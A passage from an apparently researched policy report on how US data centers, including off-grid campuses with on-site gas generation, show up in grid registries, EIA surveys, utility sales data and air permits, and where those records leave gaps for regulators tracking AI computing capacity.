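Someone with access to both lists would still have to match their entries. PJM's entry for the 60 MW site would have a random identifier, and NERC's would have a company name and a different number. The supply contract might connect the two if the company that signed it also registered with NERC. If the landlord signed the contract and a hired operator registered, matching the entries would require the agreement between them, which neither PJM nor NERC requires for its list.

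## Federal surveys of data center energy use

PJM and NERC track data centers because the grid has to meet their demand. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal government's energy statistics agency, can question data center operators directly, anywhere in the country. On November 27, 2026, it proposed an annual survey of data centers with at least 1 MW of IT capacity (the power available to the computers), a far lower threshold than ERCOT, PJM or NERC uses. But EIA plans to publish only totals, and the law that protects individual answers would prevent it from sharing them with an AI regulator or the public.

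### What EIA can require companies to report

EIA's main power to compel answers comes from the Federal Energy Administration Act of 1974. The act covers anyone who owns or operates a facility engaged in energy supply or "major energy consumption", so EIA can question companies that only use energy. For example, EIA's list of survey forms includes a standby weekly survey of manufacturing plants that burn coal, and response is mandatory under the 1974 act. A company that ignores a mandatory survey risks a civil penalty for each day it fails to answer.

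EIA collects most of its electricity data from the electricity industry. Its ten Electric Power Surveys go to companies that produce, transmit, deliver or sell electricity or keep the grid reliable (EIA 2025). A data center is a customer of those companies, so it normally fills in none of these surveys unless it owns generators large enough for Form EIA-860. In a March 2026 letter published by Warren's office, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley urged EIA to survey data centers directly and cited the 1974 act as its authority to do so.

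That authority probably covers a 300 MW campus. A 1 MW site running constantly uses about as much electricity as 800 homes, and its owner might dispute that this counts as major consumption.

### How a new survey is approved

Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a federal agency needs permission from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) before asking ten or more people or companies the same questions. The agency first publishes a notice and takes comments for 60 days. It then revises the survey, sends it to OMB and publishes a second notice, with another 30 days for public comment. OMB normally has 60 days to decide. If it approves the survey, it assigns a control number that lasts up to three years. Without a valid number, the government can't penalize anyone for not answering.

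EIA recently took another new survey, an annual one for manufacturers, through these steps. It published the first notice, *Agency Information Collection Extension with changes*, in February 2026 and the second (EIA, 2026) on May 5, at most about five weeks after the first comment period closed. At the same pace, the second notice for the data center survey would appear by early March 2027, and OMB would decide around early May. That would leave EIA enough time to run the survey in 2027, as it plans.

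OMB can approve surveys faster in two ways, and EIA has tried both for surveys of computing companies. OMB can give emergency approval for up to 180 days if waiting would probably harm the public. It can also give an agency a "generic clearance", a standing approval for small tests of new questions.

### The 2024 survey of cryptocurrency mines

In January 2024, EIA requested emergency approval from OMB to survey the electricity use of cryptocurrency mines. It argued that a rising Bitcoin price would encourage more mining while winter weather was straining the grid. OMB approved the survey within days, and response was mandatory.

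The Texas Blockchain Council, a trade association, and Riot Platforms, a large Bitcoin miner, then sued, claiming, according to Reuters, that the survey was rushed and invasive. A federal judge in Texas temporarily blocked the survey in February. About a week later, EIA agreed to abandon it, destroy the answers it had already received and use the ordinary procedure if it tried again.

The agreement ended the case before any court decided whether EIA can compel a computing company to answer a survey that went through normal comment periods. The claim that the survey was rushed is weak against the current proposal, which began with pilots and a 60-day comment period, but opponents could again object that the questions are invasive, especially if EIA asked about customers or chips.

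The halt also left EIA without a list of cryptocurrency mining sites. Some owners have since leased their sites for AI, as Galaxy did at Helios. With the 2024 answers, EIA could have checked which sites later changed use.

### The 2026 pilots

EIA started more cautiously in 2026, with three pilot studies that EIA (2026) announced on March 25. It planned web surveys in Texas and Washington State and in-person interviews in Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. It had identified 196 companies operating data centers in those areas and planned to ask each about the energy use of at least one site there. EIA ran the pilots under a generic clearance, which required participation to be voluntary.

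The questions covered energy sources, electricity consumption, site characteristics, servers and cooling. In an April 9 letter to Senator Warren, EIA (2026) said the pilots would also ask about on-site generation and each data center's type, floor area, year of construction and power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is a facility's total power divided by the power its computers use. Tristan Abbey, EIA's administrator, told Reuters that the first questions would include whether sites had backup power and what fuel it used.

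These pilots couldn't have produced a reliable state total. A company with twenty data centers could take part by reporting on only one, and if it chose the site itself, it might well have picked an efficient one. Companies could also decline to take part. To save respondents time, EIA asked different subsets of questions in different places, so some questions asked in Texas may not have been asked in Virginia. EIA mainly wanted to learn which questions companies could answer accurately.

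Abbey wrote in the letter that EIA would refine the questionnaire, test it in at least three more states, finish both rounds by September 30, and then develop a mandatory national survey. EIA proposed a national survey eight weeks after that deadline. There is no obvious public record of the second round, and EIA doesn't appear to have published results from the first. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) had found none by November 28.

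The missing results make the new proposal harder to judge. For example, if half of the 196 companies couldn't report their servers' power use separately from cooling, a national survey would have the same problem, and commenters would want to know that before January.

### The proposed annual survey

EIA's new Data Center Energy Consumption Survey (Form EIA-872) would cover every US data center with an IT design capacity of at least 1 MW, enough for about 770 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A data center designed for that capacity would have to be counted even if it were half empty.

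Under the proposed survey, a facility can be a whole building or a separate area within one, together with its cooling and backup power, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. A campus whose buildings share power and cooling also counts as a facility. Large neighboring buildings with unrelated landlords, which can be missing from PJM's registry, would each count as a separate facility.

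EIA expects 1,400 responses a year, which suggests about 1,400 facilities if each response covers one. Voltgrid News calculates from the notice that each response would take about 8.7 hours. At EIA's rate of $94.94 an hour, that is roughly $830 per response, a trivial cost for a data center. The 2027 survey would ask about energy use in 2026. Comments on the proposal are due by January 26, 2027.

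A survey is a poor way to find an undeclared site, because EIA has to know which companies to ask. It found 196 companies for the pilots and will need a similar list for the whole country. A developer that used a project company and avoided publicity could be missing from that list. A mandatory survey would help somewhat, since a company that failed to file could face a penalty if someone later found its site.

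### Whether companies would have to answer

The notice doesn't state whether the survey would be mandatory, Voltgrid News reports. Abbey's April letter suggests it will be. EIA's past practice is less clear, because its manufacturing survey is mandatory but its survey of commercial buildings is voluntary for the people who run the buildings. The data center survey would be part of EIA's commercial energy statistics. The Paperwork Reduction Act requires agencies to tell respondents whether they have to answer, so EIA will have to decide before it sends out the form.

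Requiring companies to answer could make a large difference. Texas got far more answers once it threatened to deny developers a grid connection, a penalty EIA can't impose. If EIA also made its survey voluntary, the companies with the most to hide would be the least likely to respond, and their absence would distort the totals.

### Ownership, tenants and on-site generation

According to Voltgrid News, the notice also doesn't list the questions. It describes their subject as "energy consumption and energy-related physical and operational characteristics". On-site generation fits that description, and EIA asked about it in the pilots, so it will probably appear on the final form. The names of owners and tenants fit less well, and EIA's published pilot topics don't include them.

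The pilot question about data center types might separate buildings with one user from those that rent space to many. EIA would also know which company filled in the form, but for a leased building that could be the landlord, the operator or the tenant, depending on whom EIA contacted and who held the electricity data.

Anyone who wants EIA to ask about parent companies or tenants can request it during the current comment period. EIA could still add questions before it sends the survey to OMB, whereas the Texas commission was further along in its process when it refused the Sierra Club's request. EIA would need a statistical reason to add them, such as avoiding double counting when a landlord and its tenant report the same electricity.

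The Data Center Oversight Act, which Representative Eugene Vindman of Virginia introduced on October 29, would go much further (Edwards, 2026, *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water*). It would require EIA to collect and publish information on existing and proposed data centers, including who owns them, and would allow fines of up to $1 million a day for missing or misleading reports. Companies would also have to disclose whether a facility's owners had signed nondisclosure agreements with public officials. The current Congress ends in early January, so Vindman will almost certainly have to introduce the bill again.

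### Who could see individual answers

EIA would collect the answers under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2018. When an agency promises confidentiality under this law, it may use the answers only for statistics. It can't disclose them in identifiable form for regulation, law enforcement, a court case or any other purpose that affects a particular respondent, unless the respondent consents. The answers are also exempt from release under the Freedom of Information Act. An employee who knowingly discloses protected data can go to prison for up to five years.

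If an AI regulator asked EIA for the operator and address of every data center in Ohio above 100 MW, EIA would have to refuse. It could tell the regulator how many such sites the Midwest had, as long as the number didn't identify anyone.

Other agencies and outside researchers may be able to study individual records under strict conditions. EIA's *Agency Information Collection Request for Comments* describes the security agreements it wants from people who use confidential records for "evidence building", the government's term for research that informs policy. A researcher might use the records to study how electricity use grows after a data center opens, but she couldn't tell a regulator about a 200 MW site she found in them, even if it was missing from every public map.

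The protection depends on a promise that EIA doesn't make in every survey. Forms without the promise carry a standard warning that the 1974 act requires EIA to give company-specific data to other federal agencies that request them for official use. EIA could therefore make the data center answers available to an AI regulator by collecting them without the promise. Companies would probably answer less candidly, which would make the statistics less accurate.

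A regulator with its own legal authority could avoid the problem by requiring companies to send it a copy of what they tell EIA, because the confidentiality law restricts EIA, not the companies that own the data. This would also let EIA keep its promise of confidentiality, which matters because it needs companies to cooperate every year.

### What a state total would show about a 500 MW site

EIA has promised national statistics and may not publish totals by state. Even state totals would seldom reveal a single site. A new 500 MW data center that averages 70 percent of its peak demand uses about 3.07 terawatt-hours (TWh) in a full year. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026) cites a modeled estimate that US data centers used 176 TWh in 2023, and the new site's use would equal 1.7 percent of that. The national total grows by much more than this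 each year, so nobody could identify the site from it.

The table shows how the same site would affect three imaginary states.

| State before the site opens | TWh before | TWh after | What a reader could infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two small data centers | 0.1 | 3.2 | Almost exactly what the new site uses, if EIA published the total |
| Fifteen medium data centers | 5 | 8.1 | Large growth, at one site or several |
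| 200 data centers, otherwise growing by 6 TWh a year | 40 | 49.1 | Almost nothing about the new site |

EIA would almost certainly withhold the first state's total. Suppose the two small data centers use 0.06 and 0.03 TWh. The owner of the larger of the two could subtract its own use from the total and estimate the new site's consumption to within 1 percent. Statistical agencies test for this before they publish a number. They often have to withhold a second number as well, because otherwise a reader could recover the first by subtracting the other states' totals from a regional total.

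If EIA published a state's total for 2027 but withheld it for 2028, the gap might mean that one new company had come to dominate the figures. This would be weak evidence, since EIA might also withhold the total after a company closed or merged with another.

The totals would also come late. If the 500 MW site first drew power in October 2027 and averaged 100 MW for the rest of the year, it would add only 0.22 TWh to the 2027 figures, which EIA would collect in 2028. The site's first full year of electricity use would be 2028 at the earliest, and those figures might not appear until 2029 or later, years after the building became visible in satellite images.

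State totals would be more useful for checking whether a search for data centers had missed any. Suppose researchers had used permits and satellite images to find data centers in the second state that should use about 5 TWh a year. If EIA reported 8.1 TWh, they would know to keep looking, or at least to check their assumptions about how hard the known sites were running. They still wouldn't know whether the unexplained electricity use was for AI.

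### Form EIA-861 and the new permitting law

An older EIA survey, Form EIA-861, may be more helpful for finding a site. Each year, utilities and other electricity suppliers use it to report their customer counts, sales and revenue in each state, divided into classes such as residential, commercial and industrial. Data centers are usually in the commercial class. EIA publishes the results under each supplier's name and lists the counties each utility serves.

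If a rural cooperative's sales to commercial customers rose from 0.2 TWh one year to 3.3 TWh the next, anyone comparing the two files could see that it had gained a very large customer and look for a construction site in the few counties it serves. This method works badly for a utility like Dominion, where a new 500 MW site is a small part of the growth. It is also harder to use in the competitive parts of Texas, because the company that reports the sale is generally a retailer with customers all over the state.

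A new federal law may make Form 861 more informative. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act requires EIA to change the form to cover computing sites, according to the Taiwanese report, which cites the legal news site JD Supra. The act is mainly meant to speed up permits for energy projects. The Senate passed it in November (CBS News, *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects*), and the House passed it on December 1 by 249 votes to 176 (*U.S. House of Representatives vote on Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act*, 2026). It became law on December 3 (White House, *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law*, 2026).

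The change to Form 861 is less certain than the law's status because it rests on that secondhand report. Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026), which summarizes the version released on September 30, says Section 2114 requires new reporting on data center load. That version defines a "data center entity" as an electricity user, or a group of users at one location, whose main purpose is to house computing, networking or data storage equipment. The definition covers AI training, cloud computing and cryptocurrency mining, but not computers that merely support a factory or hospital. Congress may have changed the wording before passing the bill.

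If utilities had to report sales to data centers as a separate class, and EIA kept publishing each utility's figures, the public could see how much electricity each utility sold to data centers. If a utility had only one such customer, the published figure would be that customer's annual use, unless EIA withheld it. The data still wouldn't include customers' names, and if the class combined cryptocurrency mines with AI data centers, it wouldn't show conversions from one to the other.

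Section 2107(b) of the same law, in the September version, could also produce a record of ownership. It protects other electricity customers from the costs of computing loads of 20 MW or more. It counts sites under common ownership or control together, so three 8 MW data centers with the same parent would qualify even if each belonged to a separate project company. To apply that rule, a utility or regulator would have to ask who owned all three.

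Even with a new customer class, Form 861 would leave out the electricity a campus generates for itself, because it records only what suppliers sell.

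## How on-site generation keeps data centers out of these records

A data center that generates its own electricity can appear in connection records at a fraction of its real size, years after it starts running, or not at all. In mid-2026, about 2 GW of on-site generation was operating at US data centers, and developers had plans for roughly 90 GW. Those plans made up more than a quarter of all planned US data center capacity, according to Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid*, a report by the energy data company Cleanview.

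Descriptions of these sites can be unreliable. Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros complain in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (2026) that people use "behind-the-meter," "off-grid," "islanded" and "microgrid" interchangeably. A campus that its owner calls off-grid may have a grid connection for emergencies, and that connection leaves records.

### Four ways to combine on-site power with the grid

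In the simplest arrangement, the grid supplies all the power except during outages, when the generators run. A 500 MW campus must then request 500 MW from the grid, and its meter records everything it uses. Connection queues, PJM's registry and utility sales figures all reflect its full demand, and the backup generators add details to its Texas and PJM files.

Other campuses run their own power plants every day and take the rest from the grid. The size of the grid request then depends on how much backup the owner wants in case the plant fails. Holbrook and colleagues compare two 1,000 MW data centers that each have 1,200 MW of on-site generation. One keeps a grid connection large enough for its whole load, so its request shows 1,000 MW although its meter may register almost nothing. The other can import only 250 MW, so if its plant failed, it would have to find 750 MW elsewhere or shut down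 that much equipment. Its request therefore understates its load, and meter readings understate the load of both data centers.

Temporary on-site power, which the industry calls bridge power, suits developers who can't wait for a connection. Vantage, a data center company, has run a site in Sterling, Virginia, on eight gas turbines since September 2025 because the local utility couldn't connect it for years. It plans to join the grid eventually, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*. If a developer like this applies for grid service at the outset, the utility's records will show the full load the developer wants. But the queue will list the project as still waiting for power even though its computers are already running.

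A campus with no grid connection makes no connection request, so no utility studies it. No utility meter records its electricity use, no supplier files a registry entry for it with PJM, and no utility reports sales to it on Form EIA-861. Thomas reports that the Joule campus in Utah and the Monarch campus in West Virginia are both planned without grid connections. Orders for the two campuses total 6 GW of gas engines.

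Some data centers can't draw power from the grid but are still connected to it through a neighboring power plant that sells surplus electricity to the grid. The plant needs a generator connection, so it would normally appear in a generator queue. In Texas, the data center must also go through the large-load process, even if the plant is new, because ERCOT studies the load and the generator separately.

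### A 500 MW campus that asks for 50 MW

ERCOT's queue for large loads starts at 75 MW, measured by the peak demand of the whole site. A campus that needs 500 MW at its peak therefore counts as 500 MW, even if it generates 450 MW itself and asks the grid for only 50 MW. Senate Bill 6 also refers to a site's total load, so its disclosure duties would probably apply to this campus.

ERCOT classes such a site as a "withdrawal-limited private use network." ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026), which records the rule changes that the state commission approved in June, defines this as a site that has a large load and its own generation and may take only a set amount of power from the grid. The developer's schedule must include both the site's peak demand and its grid limit. ERCOT would therefore know, for example, that a campus limited to 50 MW from the grid could have a peak demand of 500 MW. It also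 uses the full demand when it checks that a single fault can't disconnect more than 1,000 MW of load.

To be studied this way in Batch Zero, the data center company and the generator company had to sign ERCOT's *Withdrawal-Limited Private Use Network Designation* (2026). On the form, they had to give both companies' names, the data center's address, its number in the load queue and the plant's number in the generator queue. The load queue is confidential but the generator queue is public, so a completed form would let someone match an unnamed data center to a named power plant. The public can download only the blank form, and ERCOT treats customer-specific information that utilities submit in this process as protected. Developers had to submit the form by July 10, 2026, so later applicants must wait for whatever process follows Batch Zero.

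Once the campus is running, most of its demand is missing from the grid's statistics. Moorty's *Co-Located Load Generation in ERCOT* explains that ERCOT counts only the net load of a private use network in each 15-minute interval. When the campus uses 500 MW and generates 450 MW, ERCOT counts 50 MW. If its demand falls by a tenth, to 450 MW, while the generators keep running at full output, ERCOT counts zero. At full use all year, the campus would consume 4.38 TWh but buy only 0.44 TWh from the grid.

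Other grid operators may measure the same campus differently. *Latest Developments in Large Loads* (Thomas and Zhao, 2026) reports that the Energy Department, in the letter that prompted FERC's work on large loads, proposed studying combined sites by how much power they ask to send to the grid or take from it. Engineers would then start from 50 MW. That is a reasonable way to size a power line if the site reliably stays within its limit, but the resulting record could be a poor guide to how many computers are there.

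In PJM, the treatment of on-site generation has been in dispute for a year. Day Pitney's *Federal Energy Regulatory Commission Orders Major PJM Tariff Reforms for Co-Located Load* (2025) reports that FERC found in December 2025 that PJM's planning didn't fully account for loads with their own generation. PJM's existing rules for such generation let a customer subtract it from its demand. FERC also found these rules unjust and unreasonable, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Addresses Arguments on Rehearing and Requires Additional PJM Tariff Revisions* (2026).

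In February 2026, PJM proposed keeping the old treatment only for generators of up to 50 MW, according to CES's *PJM Responds to FERC's December Order on Co-Located Load*. The campus's 450 MW plant would be nine times that limit. *FERC Greenlights PJM Co-Located Load Framework in Part* (Wilson, Li and Grostefon, 2026) explains that on June 18, FERC told PJM to revise its interconnection procedures and transmission services for these sites again. Ending the subtraction would give PJM's planners a better count of large campuses, though the campus's contract for grid power could still show only 50 MW.

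The table compares this campus with an otherwise identical one that generates all 500 MW itself and has no grid connection. The ERCOT row applies if the campus is in Texas, and the PJM row applies if it is in PJM's region.

| Record | Asks the grid for 50 MW | No grid connection |
|---|---|---|
| Utility's connection file | A 50 MW request, perhaps with the full demand | None |
| ERCOT's large-load file | 500 MW of demand and the 50 MW limit | None |
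| PJM's registry | Probably an entry, but the size could depend on PJM's manuals | None |
| NERC's list, April draft | A company name, if the site connects at 60 kV or above | None |
| Form EIA-861 | Up to 0.44 TWh a year within the supplier's sales | No utility sales |
| Form EIA-872, if OMB approves it | Full electricity use, published only in totals | Full electricity use, published only in totals |

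An outsider might find the 50 MW campus through its power plant in the generator queue, but the power plant at the campus with no grid connection isn't in that queue.

### Why the duties follow the connection

Most of these duties begin when someone asks for grid service or connects to the transmission system, however much electricity the site uses. ERCOT's planning guide covers "any request to interconnect or modify" a large site's connection. NERC's April draft applies only to sites connected at 60 kV or above, PJM relies on electricity suppliers for its registry, and Form 861 covers electricity sales. A company that burns gas in its own turbines to run its own computers may never request a connection, connect at that voltage, or buy electricity from a supplier.

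This approach makes sense for rules that protect a shared network. An isolated campus can't overload its neighbors' power lines, and other customers don't have to pay for its substation. A regulator looking for computing capacity has a different concern, because 500 MW of computers can do the same work on or off the grid.

FERC's legal authority is also harder to establish the more separate a site is from the grid. A data center beside a power plant may connect only to the plant's equipment, with no direct link to the grid that FERC regulates. Several parties argued on these grounds that parts of the PJM case belonged to the states, according to JD Supra's *FERC Orders PJM to Reform Tariff for Co-Located Generation and Load*. FERC went ahead, but the plant in that case was connected to PJM's transmission system. FERC would have much less to regulate at a fully off-grid campus.

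The wiring inside a campus can also change what its owner must report. ERCOT adds up the demand behind a site's grid connections. Suppose the 500 MW campus runs 50 MW of computers from the grid and the other 450 MW from turbines, with no electrical link between the two groups. The isolated computers probably wouldn't count toward ERCOT's 75 MW threshold, so ERCOT might have no file on the campus. If the owner connected the two groups, ERCOT would have a file on a 500 MW load, even though the campus could look almost the same from above.

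A few reporting requirements don't depend on a grid connection. EIA's proposed survey would cover data centers by IT capacity, so EIA would have to count an off-grid campus if it knew whom to ask. NCSL's *Data Centers Legislative Trends* (2026), a presentation by an association of state legislatures, describes state bills that would make data center operators report their energy and water use. Nebraska enacted one in 2026, New Jersey's governor vetoed another in 2025, and legislators introduced others in California, Oklahoma and Utah.

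A law that requires utilities to report data centers would miss an off-grid site. Requiring operators to report could cover the site, unless the law applies only to operators that buy power from a utility.

### State laws on off-grid supply

When one company generates the power and sells it to another that runs the computers, state law may treat the seller as a public utility and require it to file documents with the state commission. Reason's *Data Centers Use Lots of Electricity* (2026) explains that such a sale can bring a private supplier under several state and federal regulators. An off-grid campus that buys from an independent power company could therefore leave a commission record even though it never made a request to a utility.

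Under New Hampshire General Court's *Off-Grid Electricity Provider* (2025), a section of state law that took effect on August 1, 2025, an off-grid supplier isn't a public utility and is exempt from the state's utility laws. The section doesn't require the supplier to register or report its customers. A supplier loses the exemption if it connects to the grid, even for backup, or runs a line across a public road. Environmental, health and safety permit requirements still apply, according to Latitude Media's *The growing free market push to let data centers go off grid*.

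Senator Tom Cotton proposed a federal version in January 2026, which would exempt a supplier from federal regulation as long as it stayed unconnected to the wider grid. The bill would do more to protect power companies from utility regulation than to hide data centers from FERC, which has no register of them.

Utah's law could leave more of a record of these data centers. It covers customers that want 100 MW or more within five years and gives the utility 90 days to decide whether it can serve them without major investment. Latitude Media's *Utah is taking a different approach to new data center load* explains that if the utility can't, the customer may arrange its own supply, either connected to the grid or entirely separate. A developer that did this would have told the utility how much power it wanted before going off-grid. That request is worth keeping, since a utility might otherwise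 treat it as a canceled project.

Ohio requires approval for on-site power plants, but Thomas reports that a 2025 law created a 45-day approval process with no public notice, no hearing and no duty to consult local officials. In Wyoming, some developers build inside existing industrial parks to avoid an 18-month state siting review. Pillsbury's *Powering Data Centers* also lists North Dakota, Oklahoma and Texas among the states whose rules allow data centers to use on-site gas generation. A shorter process with fewer participants produces fewer documents, though easier approval doesn't necessarily mean secrecy.

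### How much on-site generation there is

In its first count, Cleanview found 46 US sites that planned a combined 56 GW of their own generation, as Marshall (2026) reported on February 5 in *Data centers increasingly turn to off-grid gas*. According to *Bypassing the Grid*, Cleanview's summary of that count, researchers used permits and equipment deals rather than press releases, and identified specific equipment deals at about two-thirds of the projects.

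Cleanview's updated count, with data through May 2026, includes 59 sites with about 90 GW of planned on-site capacity. Cleanview also searched financial filings, utility filings and press releases, and checked construction on satellite images. Planned on-site capacity rose by about 60 percent between the two editions, but its share of all planned data center capacity fell from roughly 30 percent to a little over 25 percent, apparently because plans for grid-connected data centers grew even faster.

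BloombergNEF, an energy research group, counted 115 projects worldwide with about 114 GW of planned on-site gas power. Bloomberg Law's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) reported on March 9 that only 2 GW was operating. Almost 90 percent of the projects, or about 100, were in the United States, more than twice the number Cleanview had found a month earlier. BloombergNEF included news reports and company announcements, so it probably accepted weaker evidence that a project was real. It is reassuring that the two organizations found similar operating capacity, but both relied on many of the same kinds of documents.

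Neither figure measures how much capacity is missing from grid records. Cleanview's 90 GW includes sites that have applied for a grid connection or intend to, so the capacity that never enters a queue should be smaller. But both counts rely on public information, so they would miss a developer that kept its plans out of permits, filings and the news.

Far less has been built than planned. The table uses Thomas's figures for the updated count, with averages calculated from them.

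| Status of the on-site generation | Sites | MW | Share | Average MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 33 | 53,291 | 60% | 1,615 |
| Permitted | 16 | 32,476 | 36% | 2,030 |
| Under construction | 6 | 1,094 | 1.2% | 182 |
| Operating | 4 | 1,990 | 2.2% | 498 |

As in the Texas queue, the least advanced projects tend to be the largest. The 49 sites with only an announcement or a permit average 1,750 MW, while the ten with generation built or under construction average 308 MW. Phased building may explain some of this gap, because a developer can announce a whole campus and then install generators for the first few buildings.

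One company, Elon Musk's xAI, accounts for about three-quarters of the operating total, with 1,498 MW at its two Colossus sites near Memphis. Another 360 MW is at Stargate Abilene in Texas, which the developer Crusoe built for OpenAI, and the remaining 132 MW is at Vantage's Virginia site.

The 1,094 MW under construction counts only sites where the power plant itself was being built. Thomas elsewhere gives a figure of about 7.8 GW, which includes campuses where work on the data center had started but the generators might not have arrived. At Stargate Frontier in Texas, for example, five buildings were going up but no power equipment was visible from space. BloombergNEF's figure of 7.5 GW under construction may be based on a similarly broad definition. The narrower count is better for estimating how much on-site power will be available soon, and the broader one is better for deciding which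 sites to watch.

### Why plans exceed forecasts

Enverus, the data vendor that made the Batch Zero forecast described earlier, expects much less on-site power than developers have announced. In August, it estimated that on-site generation will serve 22.5 GW of new US data center demand from 2026 to 2030, about 36 percent of the data center capacity it expects the country to add (Haubert, 2026, *Behind-the-meter generation forecast*).

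Part of the difference arises because Cleanview adds up generating capacity, whereas Enverus's 22.5 GW is the demand that the generators will serve. An off-grid site needs spare generators because it can't draw power from the grid when one breaks. Enverus expects industrial sites to install 31.6 GW of generation to serve 25.5 GW of demand. At the same ratio, the data center demand it forecasts would require about 28 GW of generation, still less than a third of Cleanview's 90 GW.

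The forecast also stops in 2030, and some developers' plans run well beyond that. Joule's campus in Utah would reach 12 GW in 2032. Fermi America, a Texas developer, has described a campus of up to 17 GW, partly powered by nuclear reactors that are years from getting permits.

Many projects will also fail to raise enough money. Holbrook and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis put the cost of a power plant for an off-grid data center at about $5 billion per gigawatt of IT capacity. Lenders want a creditworthy tenant before they pay for the plant, tenants want a believable schedule before they sign, and the developer needs money for equipment deposits before it can offer that schedule. Fermi America describes its campus as under construction, but Cleanview's satellite images showed no noticeable activity for months, because Fermi had no tenant and couldn't raise the money to build.

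Even documents can overstate a project's capacity. At the Nexus Hubbard campus in Texas, a pending air permit covers 5,230 MW of generators, but Holbrook and colleagues found a gas contract large enough for only about 750 MW. The developer may sign more contracts, or it may have applied for the largest plant it thought it might need. Taking the permit at face value would count about seven times the capacity that the gas contract supports.

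SemiAnalysis is nevertheless more optimistic than Enverus. It tracks 75 GW of binding equipment orders for on-site power at AI data centers, including about 20 GW placed in the second quarter of 2026. An order with a deposit is much better evidence than an announcement. But SemiAnalysis also describes buyers who ordered turbines without having a site, and a resale market supplied partly by failed projects. Some machines will arrive after 2030 and others will be spares, so the orders don't amount to 75 GW of computers.

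Enverus's forecast could still be too low. The company badly underestimated how many projects would qualify for Batch Zero, although qualifying for a study is much easier than building a power plant. On-site generation will probably serve tens of gigawatts of data center demand by 2030, but there is little agreement on how many.

Thomas expects between 2.8 and 3.2 GW of on-site generation at US data centers by the end of 2026, and SemiAnalysis expects it to power about 3 GW of IT capacity. For the end of 2027, Thomas gives a range from 5 GW, if many projects are delayed, to 13 GW, if every project with a signed tenant finishes on time. The upper figure seems unlikely because New Mexico has already blocked a gas pipeline for one of the largest projects, OpenAI and Oracle's 2.45 GW Project Jupiter.

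### Whether these sites join the grid later

Many on-site power plants are meant to be temporary, which weakens the claim that they keep data centers out of these records. Holbrook and colleagues call this temporary supply, known as bridge power, the most popular approach, and Thomas considers the move from on-site power to the grid the most striking pattern in his research. If they are right, most of these sites will eventually have a utility account and a meter, and will appear in the records.

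The sites already running support this view, since at least three of the four had a grid connection or planned one. Colossus 1 used gas turbines until it got a grid connection. Stargate Abilene installed turbines so it could start work before its full connection was ready. Vantage intends to connect when its utility can serve it.

Plans for connecting the next group to the grid are more mixed. Meta is building 400 MW of generation in New Albany, Ohio, with no grid connection, according to Thomas. Its plant in Bowling Green, Ohio, will also run separately from the grid under a ten-year energy contract. But Thomas expects that site to connect eventually, because it is within a few hundred feet of a large substation and Meta has told local officials that it will pay for substations and transmission lines to serve its data center. SemiAnalysis also describes OpenAI's 1.4 GW campus in Shackelford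 County, Texas, and Google's campus in Armstrong County as off-grid.

These owners have a reason to connect to the grid later, because it would make their power more reliable. Holbrook and colleagues have seen projects that expect to run 99 or 99.9 percent of the time on their own power and to cut the remaining downtime by about 90 percent with a grid connection. But an owner that has paid billions for a power plant may not want to pay for transmission upgrades too, and the local grid may have no spare capacity. Four operating sites are too few to predict whether the owners of the other 55 will connect.

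For bridge sites, the application date matters as much as the connection date. In Northern Virginia, where the wait can reach seven years, a developer that wants grid power has a strong reason to apply immediately. The utility would then know the site's location and planned size before the first turbine arrived. If the developer waits until its campus is running, the utility could be unaware of the site for years. Public records usually wouldn't identify the site in either case, because even an early application would usually appear only as part of a total.

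Meta's data center in El Paso shows how long the gap in measured demand can last. For its first five years, it will run on 813 small gas generators with a combined capacity of 366 MW. The local utility, El Paso Electric, will then likely seek approval to connect them to its transmission system. The utility helped arrange the contract, so it has known about the site from the start. But power from those generators wouldn't appear in its electricity sales until the early 2030s, long after the computers start running.

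A site that connects to the grid late may still never appear in these records at full size. Liberty Energy, which supplies power to data centers, is planning a 2 GW campus in West Texas with a partner. It told investors in July 2026 that the campus would start on its own power and might connect to the grid in 2028, but didn't say how large the connection would be. Most of the campus would stay inside a private use network, so even after it connected, ERCOT's demand figures would include only the power it drew from the grid.

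## Finding off-grid data centers through other records

A campus that generates all its own electricity still needs land, fuel and engines, and it usually needs an air pollution permit. Air permits are the best place to start, because they give a location and often a list of machines. The other records help show whether anyone is building the plant and who might use it.

| Record | Who publishes it | When it appears | What it shows | What it misses |
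|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air permit | State or local environmental agency | Usually before the power plant is built | Location, machines, emissions | Exempt temporary units, often the tenant |
| Gas pipeline filing | FERC or a state agency | Often a year or more before gas flows | Route, pipe size, sometimes the customer | Gas that arrives by truck |
| Form EIA-860 | EIA | Yearly, with monthly updates | Each generator, its location and operator | Plants with no grid connection |
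| Land, tax and building filings | Counties, cities, some state agencies | Before or during construction | Buyer, site, planned spending | Owners behind a project company |
| Equipment orders | Manufacturers, buyers, securities filings | Months or years before delivery | Who bought how much | Often the destination |
| Satellite and thermal images | Image companies, researchers, journalists | From land clearing onward | Construction, machines, heat | Who uses the site |

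### Air permits

The public learns more from a gas plant's air permit when the plant could emit more pollution running at full power all year. Holbrook and colleagues explain that a plant able to emit more than 250 tons a year of one pollutant generally goes through a full review, with pollution modeling and at least 30 days of public comment. The threshold can be far lower where the air is already bad, such as 25 tons of nitrogen oxides in Dallas and Houston. In their example, a gas plant reaches 250 tons of nitrogen oxides at about 259 MW, though a plant with cleaner engines could be larger and stay under the threshold.

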